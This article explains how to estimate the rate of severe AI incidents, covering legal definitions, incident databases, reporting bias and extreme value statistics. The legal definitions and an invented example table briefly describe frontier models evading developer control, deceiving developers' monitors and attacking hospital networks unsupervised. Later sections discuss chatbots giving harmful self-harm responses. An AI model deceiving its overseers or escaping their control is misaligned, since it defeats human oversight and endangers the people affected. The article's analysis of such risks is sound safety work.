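# Estimating the frequency of severe AI incidents from leading indicators

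## Why the rate of severe AI incidents is hard to estimate

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or, in some definitions, nearly causes it. A severe incident is one whose harm exceeds a stated threshold, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money. The rate of severe incidents is the expected number per unit of time, usually a year. Insurers need this rate to set premiums, and regulators need it to judge whether a safety measure has worked. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists both purposes among the uses of incident reports.

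Dividing the number of severe AI incidents by the years of observation gives an unreliable estimate of their rate, because there are so few incidents that chance alone can change the count by a large factor. The systems in use and the number of people using them also change so quickly that an average over past years may no longer describe current conditions. Extreme value statistics, which deals with rare and very large events, offers ways to relate the rate and size of such events to changing conditions. Whether these methods help with AI depends first on which events are counted.

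### What counts as a severe incident

There is no generally accepted definition of an AI incident. The AI Incident Database, a public archive launched in 2020, uses one of the broadest. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. The database includes these allegations without determining whether they are true. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, also tracks AI incidents, but its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reserves "incident" for events that led to harm and uses "hazard" for events that plausibly could have.

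Legislators have written narrower definitions, because theirs trigger duties to report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that leads to a death or serious harm to even one person's health, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or to serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the European Commission's draft guidance extends "serious harm" to any condition that puts a person in hospital or prolongs a stay there.

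California's law SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, sets a different threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than one billion dollars in property damage. The incident must also involve a frontier model, which the law defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The law classifies harm from such a risk as a "critical safety incident". It also includes any death or bodily injury that results from loss of control of a frontier model or theft of its weights (the numbers that training produces), and cases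 where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if no one is harmed.

New York first defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least one billion dollars in damage (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). An amending bill in the New York State Senate then replaced that text with California's definitions, including the figure of 50. California had also lowered its own figure, from more than 100 people in a July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly to more than 50 in a September analysis.

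Four invented events show how much turns on this.

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD incident | EU "serious incident" | SB 53 "critical safety incident" | Earlier New York "critical harm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software malfunctions and one patient dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A driverless car misreads a crossing and just misses a pedestrian | Yes | No (hazard) | No | No | No |
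| A frontier model, unsupervised, attacks hospital networks and 70 people suffer serious injury | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A frontier model deceives its developer's monitors in ordinary use and materially raises catastrophic risk; nobody is hurt | Arguable | No (hazard) | No | Yes | No |

The same year would contain three or four incidents by the widest definition and none by the narrowest. The EU and California columns each total two, but they share only one event, so equal counts can include different incidents. A rate therefore needs a stated threshold, and two published rates are comparable only if they use the same one. How quickly the count should fall as the threshold rises is a separate problem. Statisticians model it with the generalized Pareto distribution, the standard distribution for the amount by which large events exceed a high threshold.

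The rate also depends on where one incident ends and the next begins. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to record one incident or many when one model harms people across many separate deployments. Suppose a chatbot gives the same dangerous medical advice to 60 people in 60 conversations, and all of them come to serious harm. This would pass a threshold of 50 people if it were recorded as one incident, but not if each conversation were recorded separately.

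Official counts at these thresholds do not yet exist. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual aggregated reports on critical safety incidents from January 2027, and New York's equivalent reports begin in January 2028. In the European Union, the duty to report serious incidents falls on providers of high-risk AI systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has delayed the main rules for those systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for some. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the European Commission has not published its final guidance on what to report.

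### How many incidents there are

Existing databases count incidents of every size. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 percent. The annual figure was under 100 until 2022. These totals change after publication because editors keep adding incidents to past years. The OECD's monitor, which automatically collects news reports in many languages, gives much larger numbers. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database holds for all of 2025.

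Most of the 362 events in this count fall far below any of the legal thresholds for mass harm. Stanford HAI's examples from 2025 include antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok, romance scams with deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong, and cloned shopping sites that imitated a bankrupt American fabric retailer. These events harmed people, but counting them gives little direct information about how often an AI system will kill 50 people. Using the small events to learn about the large ones requires a model connecting the two.

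### The constant model

The simplest model for the timing of rare events is the Poisson process. It assumes that events occur one at a time, that the number in one period has no bearing on the number in another, and that the rate, written λ, stays the same throughout. The probability of exactly *k* events in *t* years is then

P(N = k) = e^(−λt) (λt)^k / k!

and the best single estimate of λ is the number of events divided by the number of years. A constant model is one in which neither this rate nor the distribution of severity changes over time.

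If two incidents have passed a given severity threshold in five years, the estimated rate is 2 / 5 = 0.4 a year, or one every two and a half years on average. But very different true rates are also consistent with that record. If the true rate were only 0.05 a year, the probability of two or more incidents in five years would be about 2.5 percent. If it were 1.4 a year, the probability of two or fewer would be about the same. Those two rates are the ends of the 95% interval, and they differ by a factor of 30. The record is therefore consistent with either a 5 percent or a 76 percent chance of at least one severe incident in the coming year.

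Five years without a severe incident are still consistent with a rate of more than one every two years. The estimated rate is zero, but a true rate of 0.6 a year would leave a 5 percent chance of seeing no incidents in five years, because e^(−0.6 × 5) is about 0.05. The one-sided 95% upper limit is therefore 0.6 a year. The two-sided interval that corresponds to the earlier calculation runs up to 0.74.

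More events would narrow the interval, but slowly. At 0.4 incidents a year, ten incidents take 25 years to accumulate, and the interval would still run from about 0.19 to 0.74 a year. A 25-year average would also be of little use, because the early years would cover systems unrelated to those now in use. Counting only incidents from the present generation of systems would avoid this problem but leave almost no data.

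Assuming that incidents are independent can understate the uncertainty. Thousands of organizations may run the same model, and a flaw in it can cause several incidents in quick succession. If both incidents in the example came from one flaw, the record contains only one independent event, and the interval for the rate of such flaws runs from 0.005 to 1.1 a year.

The totals for incidents of all sizes are inconsistent with a constant rate. Two years with the same underlying rate and about 300 incidents each would typically differ by some 24 incidents, but the recorded difference between 2024 and 2025 is 129. Some of that rise may come from more thorough reporting rather than from more incidents. There are too few severe incidents for the same check. The strongest sign of growth that two incidents can give is for both to fall in the second half of the five years, and under a constant rate that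 happens one time in four. With five incidents, the probability that all of them fall in the second half is about 3 percent. The rate of severe incidents could therefore climb steeply for years without the record showing it.

### What a leading indicator adds, and what it costs

A leading indicator is a quantity that forecasters can observe before incidents occur and that they expect to change with the incidents' rate or severity. Candidates include the number of people using AI systems and an AI model's score on a test of dangerous capability. If this year's usage figure becomes available only next year, it may help explain this year's incidents, but forecasters cannot use it to predict them unless they first forecast the usage itself. An indicator entered into a statistical model is called a covariate, and a statistical model whose rate or severity distribution depends on covariates is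 called a conditioned model.

How can an estimate of the rate or size of severe incidents depend on an indicator, and does such an estimate predict later incidents better than the constant model does?

More use of AI means more occasions for harm, which statisticians call exposure, and other fields routinely adjust for it. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* puts organizational adoption of AI at 88 percent and use of generative AI at 53 percent of the population within three years. In explaining its criteria, the AI Incident Database cites aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The raw number of deaths would understate that improvement because people fly much more than they did. AI capabilities also change, and a model that can run a cyberattack by itself can cause a type of incident that earlier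 models could not.

Suppose AI use doubled every year in the five-year example, from 1 unit in the first year to 16 in the fifth, and will reach 32 in the sixth. The five years then contain 31 units of use and two severe incidents. If every unit carries the same risk, we should expect 2 × 32 / 31, or about 2.1, incidents in the sixth year, compared with 0.4 under the constant model. If the rate grows only with the square root of use, the forecast is 1.0. The highest of these three forecasts from the same record is about five times the lowest.

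The record provides little basis for choosing among these assumptions. If the two incidents happened in the third and fifth years, their dates are only 1.7 times as probable assuming equal risk per unit as they are assuming a constant rate. Nearly any prior opinion would outweigh evidence this weak.

The usual conditioned model sets the logarithm of the rate equal to *a* + *bx*, where *x* is the indicator and *b* is how strongly the rate responds to it. The constant model requires estimating only *a*, while the conditioned model requires estimating both *a* and *b* from the same two incidents. Any error in *b* also has a larger effect the further *x* moves beyond the range of the data, which is where a forecast lies. If *x* rises by one unit a year and the incidents are spread evenly over the five years, the standard approximation (a rough one with so few events) gives a 95% margin for the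 sixth year of about a factor of 4 in either direction for the constant model and about 26 for the conditioned model. With 50 incidents instead of two, the factors would be 1.3 and 1.9, and including the indicator would probably be worth the wider margin if the rate were really changing.

The constant model's margin of error is accurate only if the rate is constant. If the rate is doubling every year, the model's narrow interval misses the true rate, while the wider interval from a model that lets the rate change may contain it. No general argument shows which model errs less in practice, because that depends on how fast the rate changes and how many events there are.

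Choosing between indicators is also hard, because usage, investment and benchmark scores have all risen together. If an indicator is chosen because it rose before the incidents, many others would have fitted about as well. These indicators may later diverge and then give quite different forecasts.

A modeler can avoid estimating *b* by fixing it in advance, for instance by assuming that every unit of use carries the same risk. In the doubling example, this gives an interval for the sixth year of about 0.25 to 7.5 incidents, which has the same thirty-fold spread as under the constant model but is centered on a rate that accounts for growth. The forecast of 2.1 incidents depends entirely on that assumption. It is too high if newer systems are safer per use than older ones and too low if they are more dangerous, and two incidents are too few to determine which is the case.

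## What incident records measure

Public databases count only the incidents that somebody noticed, attributed to AI and reported. The expected number of recorded incidents in a period is a product of three factors:

R = E × h × p

Here *E* is exposure, for example the number of queries, users or miles driven. The harm rate *h* is the expected number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and the reporting probability *p* is the chance that a harmful event enters the record. The expected number of harmful events, recorded or not, is *E* × *h*. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) both start from the problem that a raw incident count mixes *E*, *h* and *p*.

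Suppose that use of a system grows tenfold, the harm rate per use falls to 0.4 of its earlier level, and the probability that a harm is reported falls by half because journalists lose interest. True harm then grows by a factor of 10 × 0.4 = 4, but recorded incidents grow by a factor of only 4 × 0.5 = 2. Each use has become safer, but someone who saw only the database might conclude that the system had become twice as dangerous.

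Knowing the exposure would show that recorded incidents per use had fallen to a fifth of their earlier level, but not whether the harm rate had fallen or only the reporting rate.

### How the databases build their counts

The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in reports, mostly news articles. By Mengesha and colleagues' count, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors simply submit articles they come across, so the reading habits of a fairly small group affect *p*.

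Human editors then decide which reports describe the same event. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a second article, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response belongs to the existing incident. Editors date an incident by when the event happened if they can, and by the publication date only as a last resort. The current rules also allow separate entries for a whole campaign, such as a disinformation operation, and for its parts, so a simple count can include the same harm twice.

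The OECD automates these steps. A news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups them into events, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merges duplicates. The system adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to become a separate event. The OECD introduced this method in November 2024 and set out to reprocess its older entries the same way. Until that work is complete, a trend that spans the change compares counts produced by two different methods.

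Duplicates can change a trend considerably. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm and found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

A single entry can also represent thousands of harms. The same search of the AI Incident Database found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated that those 12 entries contained between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of the increase in harms comes from two entries, one based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

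*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains why editors cannot always avoid such entries. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could record the scandal as one incident or as one for each family, and its start and end dates are unclear.

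How harms are grouped into entries matters for an extreme value model, which treats the number of events and their size separately. A cyberattack that harms 10,000 people is one very large event, while 10,000 harmful conversations are many small events that count toward the rate. If those conversations are recorded as one entry, the distribution of severity will appear to have a heavier tail than it has.

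### What severity grades can and cannot do

Neither database was built to supply a consistent loss or casualty figure for every incident. The MIT AI Incident Tracker instead grades the harm in incidents taken from the AI Incident Database, so it is not a third independent record. It classifies 1,600 of them, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how a language model first summarizes the reports and lists the harms. In a separate step, the model grades each type of harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong grades. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now has 13 types of harm, each with five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic".

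The levels cover very wide ranges. MIT FutureTech published a version of the scale for a survey of experts, with these limits for two of the harm types:

| Level | Deaths | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3, Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more |

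California's threshold of 50 people falls within level 3 and its threshold of one billion dollars falls within level 4, so readers cannot tell from the grade alone whether an incident passed a threshold of that size.

Grades like these are ordinal, meaning that they rank incidents without measuring the distances between them. An analyst can count the incidents at or above a level and check whether that count is rising, but can't meaningfully average or sum the grades. For this reason, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses the number of incidents at each level. The generalized Pareto distribution is unsuitable for grades because it needs actual amounts, and the difference between a grade of 3 and a grade of 4 doesn't represent an amount.

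Where the levels have numerical limits, we can partly solve this problem by fitting to ranges. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that a loss is at most *x*, an incident at level 3 contributes the probability *F*($100 million) − *F*($1 million) to the fit. Statisticians call such data interval-censored. The method is valid, but a range provides much less information about each incident than an exact figure would, and the method doesn't work for harms such as damage to democratic norms, whose levels have only verbal descriptions. Mylius also does not claim that level 4 for one type of harm is as bad as level 4 for another, so taking an incident's highest grade across all types mixes scales. The "negligible" level includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so it can't be treated as a measure of small losses.

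Grading errors distort the counts most at the top of the scale. In spot-checks, Mylius found that the model's grade may differ from a human's by one or two points for roughly 20 percent of incidents. Suppose 90 incidents belong at level 3 and ten at level 4, and the model moves one in ten from each level to the other. Nine incidents go up and one comes down, so the record shows 18 severe incidents instead of ten.

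This problem seems to affect Giudici and colleagues' data. In the tracker's export of June 10, 2026, 1,166 of 1,498 incidents have the lowest positive grade for direct financial harm, and ten have the highest. If the tracker uses the limits in the table, those ten incidents each directly caused losses of at least $100 billion, which is hardly credible. It is more likely that they were misgraded.

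MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares how language models and people grade incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently graded ten incidents and then agreed on a joint answer. The team compared eight models' grades with that joint answer. It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalizes large differences more than small ones. The two reviewers' kappa with each other was only 0.31 across 100 severity ratings (ten types of harm for each incident). Several models scored at least that high against the joint answer without any change to their instructions.

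The models may therefore be about as reliable as a human reviewer, but the human standard here is low. The most consistent model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the same answer 94 percent of the time on average when the team repeated the classifications, though a model can repeat a wrong grade. The team chose the incidents to cover different types of risk rather than different severities, so the pilot provides little evidence about grades at the top of the scale, which matter most in an extreme value model.

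Abraham and colleagues had a similar difficulty with 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles. Their only overall grade was for national security impact, and they rated 72 incidents at the two lowest levels and none at "Severe". The other three do not include the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 or the fatal Uber crash of 2018. To model deaths or losses, it would be better to extract the figures from the original reports.

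### Reporting delay

Recent months look safer than they were because some of their incidents have not yet reached the database. Abraham and colleagues use nowcasting to correct for this, dividing the number of incidents recorded so far by the share they would expect to have been recorded by now, based on past delays. If a fifth of incidents are normally recorded within the first month, four recorded incidents become an estimate of 20. A fivefold increase is the largest correction they apply to deepfake incidents.

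Reporting delays differ between types of incident. For autonomous vehicles the average delay was 170 days, but the distribution that Abraham and colleagues fitted implies a median of only about 17 days. A minority of very late reports raises the average. For deepfake incidents since 2021 the median was one day, and 97.7 percent of reports arrived within four months. Before 2019, reports of deepfake incidents often took several years to arrive. A correction based on past delays will be wrong if delays are still changing.

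Nowcasting helps least with severe incidents, because dividing a count of zero by the fraction reported so far still gives zero. Incomplete reporting does increase the uncertainty. If a complete record contains no incidents, the one-sided 95% upper limit for the expected number is 3.0, but the limit rises to 15 if the record contains only a fifth of the incidents that will eventually be reported.

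Delays in recording incidents also bias a model that estimates incident frequency from an indicator such as usage. Such indicators are usually highest in the latest months, where the record is least complete, so without a correction the model will underestimate how strongly incidents rise with the indicator.

### A check against mandatory reports

California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues could therefore compare the AI Incident Database with a nearly complete record.

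Their method borrows from epidemic surveillance. It corrects counts for delay, adjusts them for exposure and media attention where data permit, and looks for lasting shifts in the resulting series. Rules based on the level and direction of risk then assign each month to one of six phases, ranging from "No Evidenced Occurrence" through "Rapid Expansion" to "Rare and Mitigated". For the comparison, the researchers classified the database's incidents and California's collisions separately.

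The two records were in the same phase in 15.3 percent of 85 months, compared with the 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, was therefore (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.123. Shifting one series by up to six months raised it to at most 0.199, so delay does not explain the mismatch.

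The two records disagree partly because the database contains so few incidents. It had none in 46 of the 85 months, and the rules put those months in a phase that California's collisions never entered. In the other 39 months the two records agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. The records also differ in scope. The database includes incidents outside California and incidents involving Tesla cars under human supervision, while California's reports include many minor collisions that would never make the news. The comparison is strong evidence against using the database's monthly counts to track collisions, but it does not test whether the database misses severe crashes.

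Incident reporting can increase even when exposure falls. In October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian. With far fewer of its cars on the road, its collisions in the state's record fell to almost none, from between six and eight a month. The risk measure based on the AI Incident Database rose because press coverage surged, although the rise was not statistically significant.

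Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can do better than the statistics. From the database's reports and their knowledge of the industry, they identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 as the main changes in risk. Their argument is plausible, but they analyzed both records in the same paper, so it was not a blind test.

Deepfakes have no mandatory record to check against. Abraham and colleagues analyzed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They adjusted the counts for exposure, using the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools on GitHub as a proxy, and for media attention, using Google searches for "deepfake". Raw counts rose sharply in 2023, but the adjusted series shifted upward in March 2022 and stayed 0.43 standard deviations above its average for the remaining 43 months. The researchers conclude that deepfake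 harm moved to a permanently higher level.

That conclusion depends on how finely the method divides the series. The main analysis finds three periods, while a more sensitive setting, which the paper also reports, finds five. With five periods, the high period begins in January 2023, and the last eight months fall back almost to the average. The regression also removes a smooth time trend, so the adjusted series shows departures from that trend rather than the level of harm. GitHub favorites don't directly measure how many deepfakes people make, because a user can mark a tool as a favorite without making one.

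### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues avoid relying on database counts where better sources exist. They begin with a "monitoring question" that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure for two periods. Direct measurement is the best evidence, then a combination of partial sources, then expert judgment. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate.

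The two trends lead to one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Mengesha and colleagues' main example concerns conversations in which American users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count a response as harmful if it encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it, whether or not anyone is hurt afterward. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot and obtained about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's tests of its models, they estimated that about 60 percent of responses were harmful until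 July 2025, falling to 8 percent by October. That gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell to about 0.55 of its earlier level. The researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Their simulation gave a weight of 58.6 percent to "Mitigating", 31.6 percent to "Unclassifiable" and 9.8 percent to "Escalating". The method moves weight to "Unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is in doubt, so these weights are not ordinary probabilities. Before that adjustment, the same assumptions imply a chance of about 82 percent that harm per conversation fell noticeably. The 95 percent interval for harm per conversation is 0.18 to 1.7 times its earlier level.

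The calculation treats the errors in harm and exposure as independent. But the harm figure is the exposure figure multiplied by the share of bad responses, so an error in the number of conversations would largely cancel out of the ratio. The estimated improvement depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behave similarly. If that assumption is wrong, better data on the number of users will not correct the estimate.

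The answer is firmer when harm is measured directly. For autonomous vehicles, where the number of crashes comes from federal reports, "Mitigating" received 91 percent. Cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams could not be classified.

### When reporting bias cancels out

Dividing one period's count by another's gives

R₂ / R₁ = (E₂ / E₁) × (h₂ / h₁) × (p₂ / p₁)

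If the reporting probability is the same in both periods, the last factor is 1, and the record shows the true trend in harm even if it misses 95 percent of incidents. This is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than levels. A constant reporting probability does not help an insurer, who needs the level.

In a conditioned model, a constant reporting probability changes only the intercept *a* and leaves the coefficient *b* unbiased. If the reporting probability changes with the indicator, *b* reflects that change as well as the change in harm. For example, if harm doubled each time use doubled, but the reporting probability halved because such incidents were no longer news, the record would show no relationship between use and harm. A model fitted to that record might still predict the number of future database entries, but not harm.

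Using shares instead of counts removes some of this bias. The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks each theme's share of coverage, so a rise in reporting that affects every theme equally cancels out, but a shift of attention from one theme to another still biases the shares.

A change in the mix of incidents can also distort the trend, even if the reporting rate for each kind stays constant. Suppose the database captures 5 percent of minor incidents and 90 percent of severe ones. A year with 90 minor and 10 severe incidents yields 13.5 entries on average. If minor incidents rise to 190 and severe ones stay at 10, the number of incidents doubles, but the expected number of entries rises by only 37 percent, to 18.5.

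Severe incidents are probably more likely to be reported than minor ones. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters: someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it, and then the report must reach the database and fall within its scope. An incident with an 80 percent chance of passing each filter has only a 26 percent chance of entering the database. At 98 percent per filter, the chance is 89 percent. A fatal crash that a regulator investigates is likely to pass all six, while a biased credit score may never be detected.

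High completeness would also limit how much changes in reporting can distort a trend. If the database captures 90 percent of severe incidents, better reporting can raise their count by at most 11 percent. If it captures only 5 percent of minor incidents, better reporting could multiply their count by up to 20. Severe incidents could therefore give a less biased trend than minor ones, though a much noisier one.

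However, neither research team measured how the probability of reporting varies with severity, and some obstacles to reporting remain even when an incident is severe. Investigators may see the damage from a cyberattack without learning that the attacker used AI, and governments may suppress reports of terrorism for national security reasons. Harm that builds up slowly across many people can be large in total without any single event that a journalist would report.

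## Modeling the largest incidents with constant parameters

Suppose an insurer has a reliable dollar figure for every AI incident above a certain size but has never seen one that cost $100 million. To estimate how often losses that large will occur, the insurer must extrapolate from the smaller ones. Statisticians usually do this with the peaks-over-threshold method, which uses only the losses above a high threshold. In its simplest form, the method keeps its parameters constant.

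### From a count of losses to a return period

The analyst begins by choosing a threshold *u*. A loss above it is an exceedance, and the amount by which it passes the threshold is the excess. Dividing the number of exceedances by the years of observation gives their rate, λ. The analyst then fits the generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses. Under this distribution, the probability that an excess is greater than *y* is

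P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ is an amount of money that sets the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the probability falls as *y* grows. Multiplying this probability by the rate of exceedances gives the rate of losses above any larger amount *x*:

rate above x = λ × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

If the shape is negative, losses have a maximum, at *u* − σ/ξ. If it is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and the probability falls exponentially. If it is positive, there is no maximum, and for very large losses the probability falls only as a power of the loss, called the tail index, 1/ξ. A loss ten times as large is about a hundredth as likely with a tail index of 2, and about a tenth as likely with a tail index of 1.

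In an invented example, six incidents a year cost more than $1 million, the scale is $2 million and the shape is 0.8. The chance that one of these incidents costs more than $100 million is (1 + 0.8 × 99/2)^(−1/0.8), or about 0.0098. The rate is therefore about 0.06 a year. The return period, which is the average time between such incidents if conditions stay as they are, is about 17 years. The answer changes a good deal with the shape:

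| Shape | Chance that an exceedance passes $100 million | Rate per year | Return period for $100 million | Return period for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0033 | 0.02 | 50 years | 2,250 years |
| 0.8 | 0.0098 | 0.06 | 17 years | 300 years |
| 1.0 | 0.0198 | 0.12 | 8.4 years | 83 years |

Raising the shape parameter from 0.6 to 1.0 makes the estimated frequency of a $100 million incident six times as high and that of a $1 billion incident 27 times as high. The further an incident's loss lies beyond the observed losses, the more its estimated frequency depends on the shape parameter.

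Five years of data would not be enough to tell which row is right. At six exceedances a year, the data would contain about 30. For an estimated shape of 0.8, the usual large-sample formula for the standard error, (1 + ξ)/√n, then gives 0.33, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 1.44. Narrowing it to between 0.6 and 1.0 would take about 310 exceedances, or 52 years of data.

A return period of 17 years means a 6 percent chance of an incident in the coming year, or a 44 percent chance over ten years if nothing changes. It doesn't mean that 17 years will pass without one. AI systems change so quickly that the ten-year figure is of little use.

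### The theorem behind the distribution

A theorem from the 1970s by Pickands and by Balkema and de Haan justifies the choice of the generalized Pareto distribution. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) summarizes the theorem as showing that generalized Pareto distributions are the only possible nontrivial limits for the distribution of excesses as the threshold rises. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know the distribution of ordinary losses, much as the central limit theorem lets us describe averages without knowing how the individual values are distributed.

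The theorem assumes that losses are independent and come from a single continuous distribution (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2023, *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*). The excesses, suitably rescaled, must also converge to a non-degenerate distribution (*Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty*, 2015). Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, note that all the common continuous distributions of statistics and actuarial science meet the convergence condition.

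AI incidents are more likely to violate the other assumptions, because several incidents can stem from one faulty model and the systems behind them keep changing. The continuous formula only approximates death counts, which are whole numbers, and the approximation is poor near a threshold of one or two deaths.

Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem describes a limit and doesn't specify how high a threshold must be for the approximation to be good.

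### Choosing the threshold

If the threshold is too low, the data include ordinary losses that follow a different pattern and bias the fit. Raising the threshold removes that bias but leaves fewer losses, so the estimates become less certain. The analyst looks for the lowest threshold at which the distribution still fits.

Incomplete records also limit how low the threshold can go. If small losses are missing, large ones make up too much of the record and the tail looks too heavy. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, saw this in the costs of nuclear accidents when they lowered their threshold below $20 million. Missing records do less harm if all losses above the threshold are equally likely to be reported, because they then lower the estimated rate without changing the estimated shape of the tail.

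If the distribution fits above a threshold *u*, it also fits above any higher threshold *v*, with the same shape and a scale of σ + ξ(*v* − *u*). In the invented example, raising the threshold from $1 million to $10 million changes the scale to $9.2 million and the rate to 0.89 a year, and the return period for $100 million is still 17 years. Analysts therefore estimate the shape at many thresholds and choose the lowest one above which the estimate stops changing, because a higher threshold leaves less data. At $10 million, five years would contain four or five incidents instead of 30.

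With real data, the estimated shape may keep changing as the threshold rises. Murphy and colleagues examined 154 flood peaks on the River Nidd in England from 1934 to 1969. The estimated shape was about 0.5 at low thresholds, which implies that floods have no maximum size, but about −0.5 at high thresholds, which implies a maximum. Two automatic methods of choosing the threshold gave shapes of 0.26 and −0.15, and the 95% interval for the second ran from −1.00 to 0.70.

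Analysts commonly choose a threshold from the data and then calculate the margin of error as if the threshold had been known in advance. Murphy and colleagues tested this on simulated samples of 1,000 values by estimating levels with exceedance probabilities from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. The nominal 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true level only 79 to 83 percent of the time. Repeating the choice of threshold on resampled data raised this to about 95 percent but made the intervals roughly 50 to 60 percent wider.

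The method did worse on data from a normal distribution, which approaches the limit very slowly. With 2,000 values, the ordinary intervals contained the true level 75 to 51 percent of the time, and the wider ones only 87 to 76 percent. Someone analyzing AI incidents would have far fewer than 2,000 losses and could not know how slowly the distribution of losses approaches the limit.

### What comparable losses look like

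Because there are so few AI losses, one option is to look at the shape parameter in fields with longer records. In *The Modelling of Operational Risk*, Moscadelli (2004) analyzed more than 47,000 losses from fraud, system failures and similar causes at 89 banks. Chen and Wang collect his tail indices and those from many other studies. The last column below applies the reported ranges to the invented example, keeping the scale at $2 million.

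| Losses | Tail index | Shape | Return period for $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational losses at banks, by business line | 0.7 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.4 | 3.3 to 15 years |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | 1.4 to 1.7 | 2.4 to 3.3 years |
| Nuclear accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | 1.4 to 1.7 | 2.4 to 3.3 years |

Nearly all of these tails are heavier than the one in the example. But the review is not a representative sample, because Chen and Wang were looking for infinite-mean losses. The individual estimates are also uncertain. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) reports that six of the eight business lines had an estimated tail index below 1, but only two were significantly below 1.

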